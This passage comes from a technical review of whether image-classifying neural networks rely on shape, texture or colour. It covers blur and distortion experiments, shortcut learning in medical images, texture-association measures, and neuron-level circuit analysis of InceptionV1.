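| blurred | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.56 |
| distorted | 0.5, 3.5 | 6.5, 9.5 | 36 | 9 | 4 | 0.56 |

For the original pictures, the category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so S(between) is 2 × 9 + 2 × 9 = 36. Each picture lies 1 away from its category's average, so S(within) is 4. Blurring brings the categories closer together, while distortion spreads out the pictures within each one. Both reduce J from 9 to 4, so they are equally damaging by this index. If a network then kept 60% of its accuracy on the blurred pictures and 75% on the distorted ones, we would conclude that the network relied more on what the blur had removed.

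The example also shows that the index doesn't measure lost accuracy. A classifier that labelled everything below 5 a cat would still classify all twelve pictures correctly.

### Blur against distortion

Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs by the same procedure as Burgert and colleagues. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels, even across edges. To weaken shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly and so avoids seams.

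They applied both interventions at many strengths and calculated the index and the retained accuracy at each strength. At SDI values that both interventions reached, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least as these two interventions measure it.

They attribute this to matching the damage, but most of the change came before the matching. The table shows retained accuracy before that step, at one representative setting of each intervention.

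| Network | Blur | Distortion | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% | 94.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% | 95.4% |
| average of five transformers | 83.6% | 84.2% | 96.1% |

Even before matching, four of the five CNNs lost more to blur, and after matching the fifth, EfficientNet, did too. The choice of interventions therefore explains more of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues than the index does. The switch from shuffling to distortion probably matters most, because Burgert and colleagues also tried Gaussian blur in a second set of experiments and found much the same pattern as with their filter.

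The shape scores make this switch look even stranger. The two shape measures average 0.12 for grid distortion and 0.18 for fine shuffling, so by that standard distortion does slightly more damage to shape. Yet ResNet-50 keeps 72% of its accuracy under distortion and only 28% under shuffling, or 36% without the confidence threshold. The two studies may have used different copies of ResNet-50, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Both studies call their intervention shape suppression, but grid distortion bends contours while keeping parts connected, such as a cat's ears and head, whereas shuffling breaks objects apart.

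The results agree better on other points. Greyscale does the least harm to all ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested and to eleven of the twelve that Burgert and colleagues tested. Transformers generally lose less than CNNs under both blur and distortion. Jiang and colleagues found a similar difference when they used the networks' internal activations to predict brain scans of eight people's visual cortex responding to photographs. Altering the photographs given to the networks worsened the predictions from transformers less than those from CNNs.

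### How far to trust the matching

Blur weakens shape as well as texture. Jiang and colleagues found that it reduced one of their two shape measures, the correlation between the original and altered gradients, to 0.57. Some of the accuracy lost to blur may therefore reflect damaged edges. The results of Qiu and colleagues also suggest this. Their shape-trained network did worse than their texture-trained one on all four kinds of blur, whereas we would expect it to do better if blur mainly removed texture.

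The index also depends on how pictures are turned into numbers, which Jiang and colleagues do without a neural network. They shrink each picture to 128 pixels across, divide it into 21 overlapping regions of three sizes, and record how strongly each colour channel varies at different scales and positions. They compress the result to at most 512 numbers, then look for up to 15 combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories.

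These numbers still depend on where things are in the picture. Bending a picture moves its contours, so the index may count as damage a change that a CNN, with its pooling layers, largely tolerates. A distortion with an SDI of 0.5 would then be milder for the network than a blur with the same SDI, and that alone could produce the reported result. The index could also overstate the damage from blur, because blur shrinks all the values for fine detail, including any that the network doesn't need. A simple check would be to calculate the SDI of a photograph moved by five pixels, the example Jiang and colleagues use against the shape score.

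Another weakness is that the separating combinations were fitted to the same 800 photographs used to measure the damage. With up to 512 numbers per picture and only 50 pictures per category, some of the separation must come from chance patterns in this set. Any change to the pixels can disturb these patterns and raise the index without removing anything useful. Fitting the combinations to other photographs would solve this problem.

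Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, so the result doesn't seem to depend on dividing one scatter by the other. They accept that their conclusion is conditional on the interventions, networks, dataset and features they chose. Their experiment shows that the order of shape and texture can reverse when researchers choose different interventions. This undermines the general claim that CNNs rely mainly on shape, but it doesn't establish that they rely mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues' results still support a narrower claim, that a basic ResNet-50 fails on most finely shuffled photographs even though their texture remains, and that many newer networks do much better.

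### An experiment that could decide

A better test would combine the two designs. Researchers would apply shuffling, rotation of pieces, grid distortion, the bilateral filter and Gaussian blur to the same set of photographs, each at several strengths. To measure how much useful evidence each altered version retains, they could train new networks on it and test them on unseen photographs altered in the same way. If new networks reached 70% accuracy on both the blurred and the distorted photographs, the two versions would contain about equally useful evidence for a CNN. If an ordinary network then did much worse on the blurred ones, that would be stronger evidence that it relies on texture.

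This would replace handcrafted features with the kind of network under study, and using new photographs would keep chance patterns in the original set from inflating the measure. It would take a lot of computation but would be feasible. Burgert and colleagues needed about ten days on a single graphics processor to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and training on the 16 categories would require far fewer pictures.

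The experiment would also need to include networks for which the result is largely known in advance. BagNet-9 can't use anything wider than nine pixels, so a sound method should show that it relies much less on the arrangement of parts than ResNet-50 does. Unfamiliarity would remain a problem, because an ordinary network has been trained on many slightly blurred photographs but hardly any bent ones. The pairs made by Doshi and colleagues could help, because both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces and show a whole object, so a difference in the network's responses can't come from one picture being more damaged. However, the pairs measure whether a network can use arrangement, not how much it depends on it.

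If ordinary CNNs' performance fell more when texture was weakened than when shape was, in every matched pair of interventions, Jiang and colleagues' conclusion would extend beyond blur and bending. If weakening shape always did more damage, Burgert and colleagues' conclusion would stand. It seems most likely that the result would vary between pairs, because ResNet-50 responds so differently to bent and shuffled pictures. In that case, there would be no single answer to whether a CNN relies more on shape or texture, even for one network and one set of photographs.

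## When colour and texture become shortcuts

Texture is good evidence for a honeycomb, and colour for a goldfinch, so a network can rely heavily on either without fault. Reliance becomes a fault when the cue stops matching the class in the pictures the network classifies in use. Researchers call this fault shortcut learning, and detecting it takes a different test from those that measure reliance.

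### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. The paper groups decision rules by the tests they pass. Many fail even on the training images. Others fit the training images but fail on new images of the same kind, which is overfitting. A rule that also works on new images of the same kind may be either a shortcut or the intended solution. Telling the two apart requires images that differ systematically from the training set.

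In their example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are larger and always appear at the top right or bottom left, while the moons appear in the other two corners. At least three rules therefore fit these images, based on shape, position or size.

| Rule | New images of the same kind | Objects moved | Objects resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| position | works | fails | works |
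| number of white pixels | works | works | fails |
| shape | works | works | works |

The network learned to classify the objects by position, so its accuracy fell to chance when they moved. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", which means the test for a shortcut depends on what the model is for. If stars and moons stayed in the same corners wherever people used the network, the position rule would never fail. A cue is therefore a shortcut only if a rule based on it fails where the model is meant to work.

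By this standard, some of the paper's examples are stronger than others. One classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones, where such a model should also work. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Networks that miss cows on a beach are also a strong example, because people really take such photographs. The cat with elephant skin is a weaker example, because nobody needs to classify such cats. It shows which cue the network uses, but to call texture a shortcut we would need failures on pictures the model is meant to recognise, such as drawings if those are part of its task.

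### Colour as evidence and as an accident

A network can use colour in photographs of skin in a legitimate way or a doubtful one. Dermatologists check for melanoma with the ABCD rule, which covers asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation and the structures visible in the lesion. A network that uses the colours of a lesion therefore relies on evidence that doctors also use.

Doctors also mark the site of a biopsy with ink. In a collection of 12,563 photographs described in *Global Saliency* (2019), ink appears in 58% of the melanomas, 48% of the nevi (ordinary moles) and 76% of the actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage). On a test set with equal numbers of melanomas and nevi, a rule that labels every inked picture a melanoma and every other picture a nevus is right for 58% of the melanomas and 52% of the nevi, or 55% overall. A similar rule for separating equal numbers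 of actinic keratoses and nevi is right 64% of the time. Neither rule is much use alone, but a network can combine the ink with other evidence to gain a little accuracy. It would lose that gain at a clinic that photographs the skin before marking it.

A network could recognise ink by its colour or by the lines it forms, so ink isn't purely a colour shortcut. *Skin Deep Unlearning* treats rulers as well as surgical markings as sources of bias in melanoma classifiers. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* adds that how people collect and label images can also destroy useful correlations that a model could have learned.

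### Why networks learn easy cues

The usual training objective partly explains why networks learn shortcuts. Once a simple cue gives the correct label with high confidence, the error is close to zero, so training does little to adjust the weights towards another cue. According to Geirhos and colleagues, how easy a cue is to learn depends on the architecture, the training data, the objective and the method of adjusting the weights, so we can't judge it from the pictures alone.

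In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested how easily colour, shape and texture could be recovered from untrained networks. They made 100,000 pictures from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained simple classifiers to identify each cue from the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture.

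They then trained networks on pictures in which two cues predicted the label equally well. When the cues were colour and shape, colour could be recovered almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, while shape became harder to recover in some layers than it had been before training. When the cues were shape and texture, shape was easier to recover. In both cases, the cue that was easier to recover after training had also been easier to recover before it, so a cue that is easy to recover at the start seems to have an advantage.

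This experiment used simple artificial pictures and measured only what the networks encoded. A second experiment measured what networks relied on, using strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures. Half of each string carried an easy cue, which a single layer of weights could extract. The other half carried a hard cue based on exclusive-or. For two digits, exclusive-or gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so knowing only one digit doesn't help.

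Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on data with a hard cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time and an easy cue whose reliability they varied. When the easy cue agreed with the label only 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard cue, even though following the hard cue alone would have been more accurate. A network can therefore rely more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one, at least when the network is small and has 256 training examples.

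Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, counted how many pictures a small CNN needs before it learns that names go with shape, or with colour. The pictures showed coloured polygons on white, with texture in a separate fourth channel. They then gave the trained network a matching task like that of Ritter and colleagues, but with three possible matches for each new object: one with the same shape, one with the same colour and one with the same texture. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and they considered the rule learned at 70% correct.

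| Names depend on | Categories | Pictures per category | Total pictures | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 2 | 3 | 6 | 73% |
| shape | 8 | 6 | 48 | 75% |
| shape | 4 | 12 | 48 | 70% |
| shape | 32 | 3 | 96 | 74% |

The networks learned the colour rule from six pictures but needed at least 48 to learn the shape rule in the combinations listed. Feinman and Lake explain that a single pixel is enough to identify a colour, whereas recognising a shape requires combining many pixels. Each of their polygons had one uniform colour, which made colour easier to identify than it is in photographs with shadows and changing light.

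Networks don't always rely on the easiest cue. In tests by Ritter and colleagues, an Inception network trained on ImageNet matched objects by shape more often than by colour. Colour is a poor guide to many ImageNet classes, such as minivans, so a network that relied mainly on colour would make many errors in training. The risk of a shortcut is greatest when an easy cue is also reliable in the training images, as colour is for flowers.

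### Texture in real photographs

The pictures with conflicting shape and texture cover only 16 categories, and people decided in advance which texture belonged to which one. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, instead used a network's own answers to find out which textures it associates with which objects. They gave ResNet-50 and other CNNs 362,880 artificial pictures of 56 textures and recorded which of the 1,000 ImageNet labels the network chose. From the counts they calculated a Texture Association Value (TAV) for each texture i and object j:

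TAV(i,j) = PT(i,j) × [1 − TH(i)] × PO(i,j) × [1 − OH(j)]

PT is the share of pictures of texture i that the network labels j, and PO is the share of pictures labelled j that show texture i. TH and OH are entropies, which measure spread. TH is low if the network gives the pictures of a texture only a few labels, and OH is low if it gives a label to only a few textures.

In an invented example, there are two textures with 100 pictures each and two possible labels. The network labels 90 striped pictures "zebra" and 10 "waffle iron", and does the reverse for waffled pictures. For stripes and zebra, PT and PO are both 0.9 and both entropies are 0.47, so the value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.47) × 0.9 × (1 − 0.47) = 0.23. For stripes and waffle iron it is only 0.003. With two options, entropy cannot exceed 1, so neither 1 − entropy factor can be negative. With 56 textures and 1,000 labels, entropy can exceed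 1 unless it is rescaled, and the published formula doesn't include that step. Two widely spread distributions would then give two negative factors, whose product is positive.

Many of the strongest associations make sense, such as grids with window screens. Hoak and colleagues contrast two of them, waffled surfaces with waffles and paisley with aprons. A waffled surface separates a waffle from a pancake, but an apron without paisley is still an apron. If a network failed to recognise plain aprons, paisley would be a shortcut, whereas a waffled surface would still be good evidence of a waffle.

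Each photograph was assigned the texture whose typical network response was most similar to the network's scores for that photograph. Within each class, photographs with the most common texture were classified more accurately than the rest, with a difference of up to 66%.

The most interesting results are on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ImageNet models misclassify with high confidence. These are called natural adversarial examples. Some that ResNet-50 mistook for honeycombs have a honeycomb-like pattern. By this method, over 90% of the pictures had a texture other than the usual one for their true class. In up to 60%, the texture was typical of the class the network wrongly chose but not of the true class. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

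This conclusion is much less secure because the method infers the texture from the network's prediction. A network might recognise zebras in photographs only by their outline, but also label an image of stripes alone "zebra". The method will then tend to find stripes when the network labels a zebra photograph correctly and another texture when it doesn't. Accuracy will seem to depend on stripes even though the network never used them in a photograph. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that models get wrong, so we should expect the textures found there not to match the true class.

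A check with ten graduate students gives the method some support. Each chose the best of four textures for 200 ImageNet photographs, and they agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". For some snakes, people chose "swirly", presumably because of the coiled body, while the method gave "flecked", which fits the scales. But the students looked at ordinary validation photographs, most of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly, so their answers don't show that the method finds the right texture when the network is wrong. Asking people to name the textures in ImageNet-A would be a fairer test, and replacing those textures would be an even better one.

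### Everyday, medical and satellite images

If networks learn whatever works in their training data, their reliance on each cue should vary with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues tested this by applying their suppression method to 15 datasets, five each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. They used a ResNet-50 with basic training throughout. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they adjusted retained accuracy for guessing:

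adjusted retained accuracy = (altered accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on a task with ten equally common classes, the model retains (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 50% of its above-chance accuracy. Without the correction for chance, the figure would be 50/90, or about 56%.

| Images | Examples | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| everyday | pets, flowers, ImageNet | shuffling pieces did the most harm |
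| medical | blood cells, tissue, skin | greyscale did substantial harm on most datasets |
| satellite and aerial | farmland, beaches, residential areas | smoothing did more harm than in the other two groups, and greyscale also lowered accuracy |

Among the medical datasets, smoothing lowered accuracy moderately on tissue and blood cells but had little effect on skin lesions and retinas. Greyscale made no difference to chest X-rays, which have no colour to lose, so the reliance on colour is a tendency among colour medical images rather than medical models in general. Even on unaltered images, the network's accuracy averaged over classes was only 54% for skin lesions and 44% for retinas, which makes its retained accuracy there a less certain guide to what it relies on.

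Burgert and colleagues suggest that texture matters in satellite images because fields and residential areas have no distinctive outline. Scale may also be a reason, since a row of houses seen from far above becomes a repeating pattern. At that scale, smoothing may remove small objects as well as surface texture. Burgert and colleagues checked the strength of their filters on ImageNet photographs, so we don't know whether the same filter weakens texture as much in a picture of farmland.

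Earlier training on other pictures also partly determines what a network relies on. When the satellite models started from ImageNet weights, they lost up to 20% less under smoothing or greyscale and up to 7% more under shuffling, though the overall pattern of differences remained.

None of these results shows a shortcut. Colour may be good evidence of a blood cell's type, and clinics are unlikely to give the model greyscale copies of colour slides. If another laboratory's stains gave the same cells different colours and the model then failed, its reliance on colour would be a shortcut there.

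### Why more shape can be worse for skin lesions

In *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) give reasons to doubt that training a network to follow shape remedies shortcuts in magnified photographs of skin. They made versions of two image collections that kept only one or two cues. For example, they scrambled all the pixels to keep only colour, and used the lesion's silhouette to keep only shape. They trained and tested a separate ResNet-50 on each version, which avoids the domain shift that complicates most suppression experiments.

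Colour was the most informative cue by itself. Shape was more useful than texture in the smaller collection, but the reverse was true in the larger one, so even two collections of the same kind of picture can favour different cues. Removing colour did less harm than its usefulness by itself would suggest. Lucieri and colleagues think that shape and texture may be stronger evidence together than either is with colour.

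Networks trained on the original pictures did poorly when only one cue remained. But after retraining just the last layer, they performed well with colour alone in the smaller collection, and with each of the three cues in the larger one when the task was to separate melanomas from nevi. The networks had therefore encoded the cues separately to some extent, although their original classifications depended on combinations of them.

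Another experiment used the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Amplitude is the strength of each wave, and phase is its position. Phase carries much of the information about edges and outlines, so some methods for increasing shape bias make networks depend on it more. Lucieri and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures with either the phase or the amplitude randomised. The table gives their accuracy.

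| Dataset | Original | Phase only | Amplitude only |
|---|---|---|---|
| smaller collection, melanoma or nevus | 82.0% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| larger collection, melanoma or nevus | 88.5% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| smaller collection, five diagnoses | 69.1% | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| larger collection, eight diagnoses | 85.9% | 69.3% | 52.9% |
| Imagenette, a varied part of ImageNet | 97.8% | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Imagewoof, ImageNet dogs | 92.5% | 81.5% | 26.9% |

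Keeping only the phase lowers scores by 6 points on Imagenette but by 8 to 24 points on skin lesions. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that skin-lesion classifiers need complex combinations of cues, and that moving away from shape bias sometimes improves them.

The contrast with everyday photographs is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The ResNet-50 had already trained on ImageNet, the source of the last two datasets, which may have improved its results on them. With two diagnoses, a classifier can also score well above 50% by always choosing the more common one, so the near-equal figures in the first row are weak evidence that amplitude is useful. With more diagnoses, phase was clearly more useful than amplitude. The results are still a good reason to keep colour and texture in a task where doctors use both.

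### Brightness and blood vessels

*Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (dos Santos Silva and Comin, July 2026) tested networks that mark which pixels of a medical image belong to blood vessels. A network may be able to find vessels by brightness alone, even though their long, branching shape might seem essential to the task.

The first experiment used 9×9-pixel patches from microscope images of mouse brains, 539 from inside vessels and 539 from the background. A small CNN had to tell the two kinds apart. Shuffling the pixels within each patch, which destroys texture, lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. Giving every patch the same average brightness and contrast lowered accuracy more. Doing both lowered it by 7.1%, but the network still classified more than 75% of the patches correctly.

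dos Santos Silva and Comin leave open what the network was using in that last case. One candidate is the distribution of brightness values, which neither change removes. Take two invented patches of four pixels, one with values 1, 1, 1 and 5 and the other with 1, 3, 3 and 5. Adjusted to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the first becomes −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, and the second −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A network can still tell them apart in any order, because the first has a single bright pixel and the second is symmetrical.

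The second experiment removed the inside of the vessels and kept only their contours or centrelines. The researchers measured the results with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true vessel areas divided by the sum of the two areas. The score was 90% with full images, at most 57% with centrelines and at most 54% with contours. But a centreline doesn't show the vessel's width, as dos Santos Silva and Comin point out, so even a network that used shape perfectly would have had to guess it. The contour result is better evidence that these networks struggle to fill in a vessel from its outline.

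They also measured how much of the surrounding image affected each pixel's label, and this area levelled off at around 20 pixels across. On the microscope images, training on pieces 32 pixels wide was enough for the best performance. On photographs of the retina, larger pieces continued to help, perhaps because the retina has a fixed layout. The networks therefore worked mostly from local evidence, and brightness mattered more than texture, at least in the patch test. The experiments don't show whether brightness is a shortcut, because they don't test how the networks perform when another microscope produces darker vessels or a brighter background.

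### Testing for the failure itself

Two classifiers can rely on colour equally even though only one is using it as a shortcut. For example, suppose one classifies a skin lesion by the lesion's colour, while the other uses the colour of the ink beside it.

| Test pictures | Uses lesion colour | Uses ink colour |
|---|---|---|
| original clinics, colour | 90% | 90% |
| original clinics, greyscale | 70% | 70% |
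| new clinic without ink, colour | 89% | 70% |

Both classifiers have a retained accuracy of 78% on greyscale images, and only their results at the new clinic distinguish them. A suppression test still helps us choose what to check there, since a network that loses 20 points without colour should be tested on pictures whose colours vary for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

Ink can still mislead a network that shows low reliance on it. If ink changes the answer for only one patient in a hundred, removing it will barely change average accuracy, though the error may matter a great deal to that patient. The network may also have a second cue that can replace the ink in the test pictures but is missing elsewhere.

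A drop at a new clinic can have other causes, such as a different camera or different patients. Adding ink to some photographs and removing it from others, without changing the lesions, would isolate its effect. Researchers can also break the link between ink and diagnosis during training. *Global Saliency* built one training set in which 66% of the pictures in every class contained ink, so that ink alone gave no information about the diagnosis. If a network trained on that set did better at clinics without ink than one trained on the original pictures, all else equal, that link would be the likely cause.

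## InceptionV1 traced neuron by neuron

Most of the studies above changed pictures and recorded how a network's answers changed. In the Circuits project, from 2020 to 2021, researchers led by a team at OpenAI tried to work out how one network, InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), computes its answers by examining its neurons and weights. When Geirhos and colleagues tested a GoogLeNet on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, 69% of the answers that matched either one matched the texture. The project therefore helps to show what a network that favours texture contains besides texture detectors.

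The project aimed to examine all of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons and the connections between them. The online journal Distill published the results as a series of short articles, labelled as early-stage exploratory research. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that neurons, or combinations of neurons, respond to features of the image that people can understand. The second is that people can also understand the circuits these features form. The third, for which they had only anecdotal evidence, is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

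### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Rafegas and colleagues visualised the input that best activates a neuron by averaging the photographs that activated it most. The Circuits researchers instead used feature visualisation, which starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. The final picture therefore shows what causes the neuron to activate, whereas photographs show only what correlates with its activation.

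A picture made this way shows only what activates the neuron most, so the researchers also looked at ImageNet photographs that activate it strongly, moderately or weakly. These dataset examples can reveal a second kind of image that the neuron responds to.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah describes a neuron that responds to photographs of dog heads. The photographs alone are not enough to tell what it detects, which might be only the snout or a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualisation produced eyes, a snout and fur, arranged roughly as they are on a head, which is good evidence that the neuron responds to more than fur.

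For finer questions, the researchers drew artificial images and varied one property at a time, such as the orientation of a line. A graph of a neuron's activation against that property is called a tuning curve. Neuroscientists use the same method on animals.

The next step was to read the weights. The weights from one neuron to another form a small grid, often 5×5, positive where the first neuron excites the second and negative where it inhibits it. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the task to working out what a compiled program does without knowing its variable names. A weight of 0.8 between two numbered neurons means little until we know what each responds to, so they label the neurons with their feature visualisations, then look at the largest weights first.

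An explanation of a circuit should also predict the effects of changing that circuit. Olah reports that removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. The most demanding test is to set a new circuit's weights by hand, without copying the originals, and compare its behaviour with the trained circuit's.

### From colour contrast to black and white

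Most neurons in InceptionV1's first layer are Gabor filters or colour-contrast units. Gabor filters respond to edges or stripes in a particular orientation. Colour-contrast units respond to one hue on one side and roughly the opposite hue on the other, like the double-opponent filter described earlier. The colour selectivity index can identify neurons that respond to colour, but the weights also show what later layers do with their output.

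Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that colour-contrast units come in families covering different orientations and pairs of hues. In the second layer, some neurons combine Gabor filters of opposite sign and so respond to an edge whichever side is lighter. The negatives used in experiments swap the light and dark sides of every edge. If a network has many such neurons, this swap alone seems less likely to make it fail.

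Colour and black-and-white patterns also follow partly separate paths. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) analysed the size of the weights between InceptionV1's first two layers and found that connections differed most between neurons that responded to colour and those that responded to black and white. In AlexNet, whose first layers are split into two separate branches, one regularly specialises in colour and the other in black-and-white edges. Tamura's two-stream networks mostly divided in a similar way.

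From the fourth layer on, InceptionV1 has parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Nine neurons in the fourth layer respond to colour on one side and black and white on the other, and all nine are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If each had an independent one-in-eight chance of being in that branch, the probability of all nine being there would be (1/8)⁹, or about 1 in 134 million. The branch has the layer's largest filters, which might suit colour, but filter size can't be the whole explanation because the branch with the same filter size in the next layer specialises in curves.

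The fourth layer also contains neurons that respond to the absence of colour. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from neurons that respond to colours, so they compute roughly this:

black and white = NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 OR …)

A neuron can do this with the usual sum and ReLU. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a black-and-white detector has a bias of 1 and a weight of −2 for each of three colour neurons.

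| Patch | Red neuron | Green neuron | Blue neuron | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| faint red | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| strong red | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| red beside green | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −2.6 | 0 |

Any one strong colour switches the detector off, and adding a second has no further effect. The formula is only approximate, because a logical NOT would give either 0 or 1, while the faint red patch produces a response in between.

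These neurons are another reason to be cautious about greyscale tests. Converting a photograph to greyscale stops colour neurons from responding, but it should also activate black-and-white detectors across much of the picture. The researchers suggest that these detectors can help recognise greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet classes than in others. If so, converting a photograph of a goldfinch to greyscale removes colour evidence for the goldfinch and may also add evidence for a class whose training photographs were often black and white.

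Later neurons combine these signals into larger patterns. One neuron in the fifth layer responds to black and white in the centre with colour around it. Others respond to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, and these appear as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

### Fur and fine detail

Detectors of simple textures, such as hatching and fine or coarse patterns, become common in the third layer. In the fourth, some neurons respond to simple fur-like patterns. The fifth layer combines these into oriented fur detectors, which respond where hairs converge or diverge in a particular direction, as they do along a parting in someone's hair. The network probably learned these detectors because ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs.

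An oriented fur detector responds to texture and to how pieces of texture fit together, so it is hard to classify as either a texture detector or a shape detector. At a parting, the hairs on each side lie in different directions, which breaks the uniformity that makes fur a texture. Cutting a dog photograph into small squares and shuffling them would keep most of the fur but disrupt many of the partings.

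*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines a less expected family of 15 neurons in the fourth layer. They respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail (high frequency) and the other only gradual changes (low frequency). A typical example is the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, in focus against a blurred background. Each neuron responds most strongly to a particular direction of change, and together they cover all directions.

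To see how the network produces this response, the researchers summarised the incoming weights with a method that finds a few patterns shared by many neurons. Most of the large weights came from two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine detail of almost any kind and one that responds to smooth areas. A high-low frequency detector receives positive weights from the fine-detail group on one side and the smooth-area group on the other, and negative weights from the same groups with the sides swapped. The other detectors in the family have the same arrangement, rotated. The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all about 30% of the way through the network.

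### How colour and texture help to find shape

Where fine detail meets a smooth area, one object often ends and another begins. High-low frequency detectors respond to this contrast, but they also respond to it within a single object, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, so the fifth layer combines their output with other evidence. One boundary detector in that layer receives positive weights from high-low frequency detectors, edge detectors, colour-contrast units and neurons that respond to the ends of lines. Of the 20 neurons in the fifth layer with the strongest connections to high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

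Boundary detectors usually respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail. For example, a hypothetical detector could take input from two units, one that subtracts the amount of detail on the right from the amount on the left and another that does the reverse. After ReLU, the detector would add the two outputs.

| Detail on left | Detail on right | Left-minus-right unit | Right-minus-left unit | Boundary detector | Result without ReLU |
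|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how reading weights can mislead. Voss and colleagues often estimate how neurons influence others two layers later by multiplying the weights of both layers and ignoring the ReLU between them. For a boundary detector, the positive and negative effects then cancel, so fine detail seems to have no influence. They point out this failure and suggest measuring the influence for particular images instead.

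Colour also helps the network find lines. According to Olah and colleagues' study of symmetrical circuits, colour-contrast units of every hue excite a line detector when the colour changes across the line and inhibit it when the colour changes along the line. A vertical line detector therefore responds more strongly when one side is red and the other green, or when one is blue and the other yellow. The particular colours matter little because the network uses colour as evidence of a contour.

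This complicates experiments that weaken one cue at a time. Blurring a photograph of a hummingbird removes the texture of its feathers, but also the difference in detail between bird and background that helps the network find the bird's outline. Converting the photograph to greyscale also removes some evidence for lines and boundaries. A drop in accuracy after either change could therefore come partly from weaker information about shape, even if a person can still see the outline easily.

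It may also help explain why the background mattered so much in the tests with conflicting cues. When style transfer covers both a cat and its background with elephant skin, there is little difference in detail across the cat's outline. A white background restores that difference, and Wolff and Wolff found that a ResNet-50 then followed shape much more often. Another explanation is that a textured background makes the textured area larger. The Circuits researchers did not report tests on such pictures.

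### Are the curve detectors really detecting curves?

The project's researchers most thoroughly investigated ten neurons in the fifth layer. Each responds to curves in a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The researchers chose these neurons partly because many people already accepted that CNNs detect edges but doubted that they detect anything more complicated.

Feature visualisation consistently produced curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. They tested drawn curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. When they rotated photographs that strongly activated one neuron, that neuron responded less and the neuron for the next orientation responded more.

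For one neuron, a researcher sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the activations. Nearly all the pictures that activated it most strongly contained a suitable curve. Weighted by activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of the neuron's total output. The rest is less certain, because many of the remaining pictures contained faint curves that the researcher had missed, but some may have activated the neuron for another reason.

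Tests with drawn curves also showed that the neurons respond to curves of many colours and brightnesses, whether the shape is an outline or filled in. Their response to photographs doesn't depend on a particular texture. However, they respond somewhat more strongly when the two sides of the curve have different colours, and a tiny change in a drawn curve's orientation or radius sometimes changes their activation greatly.

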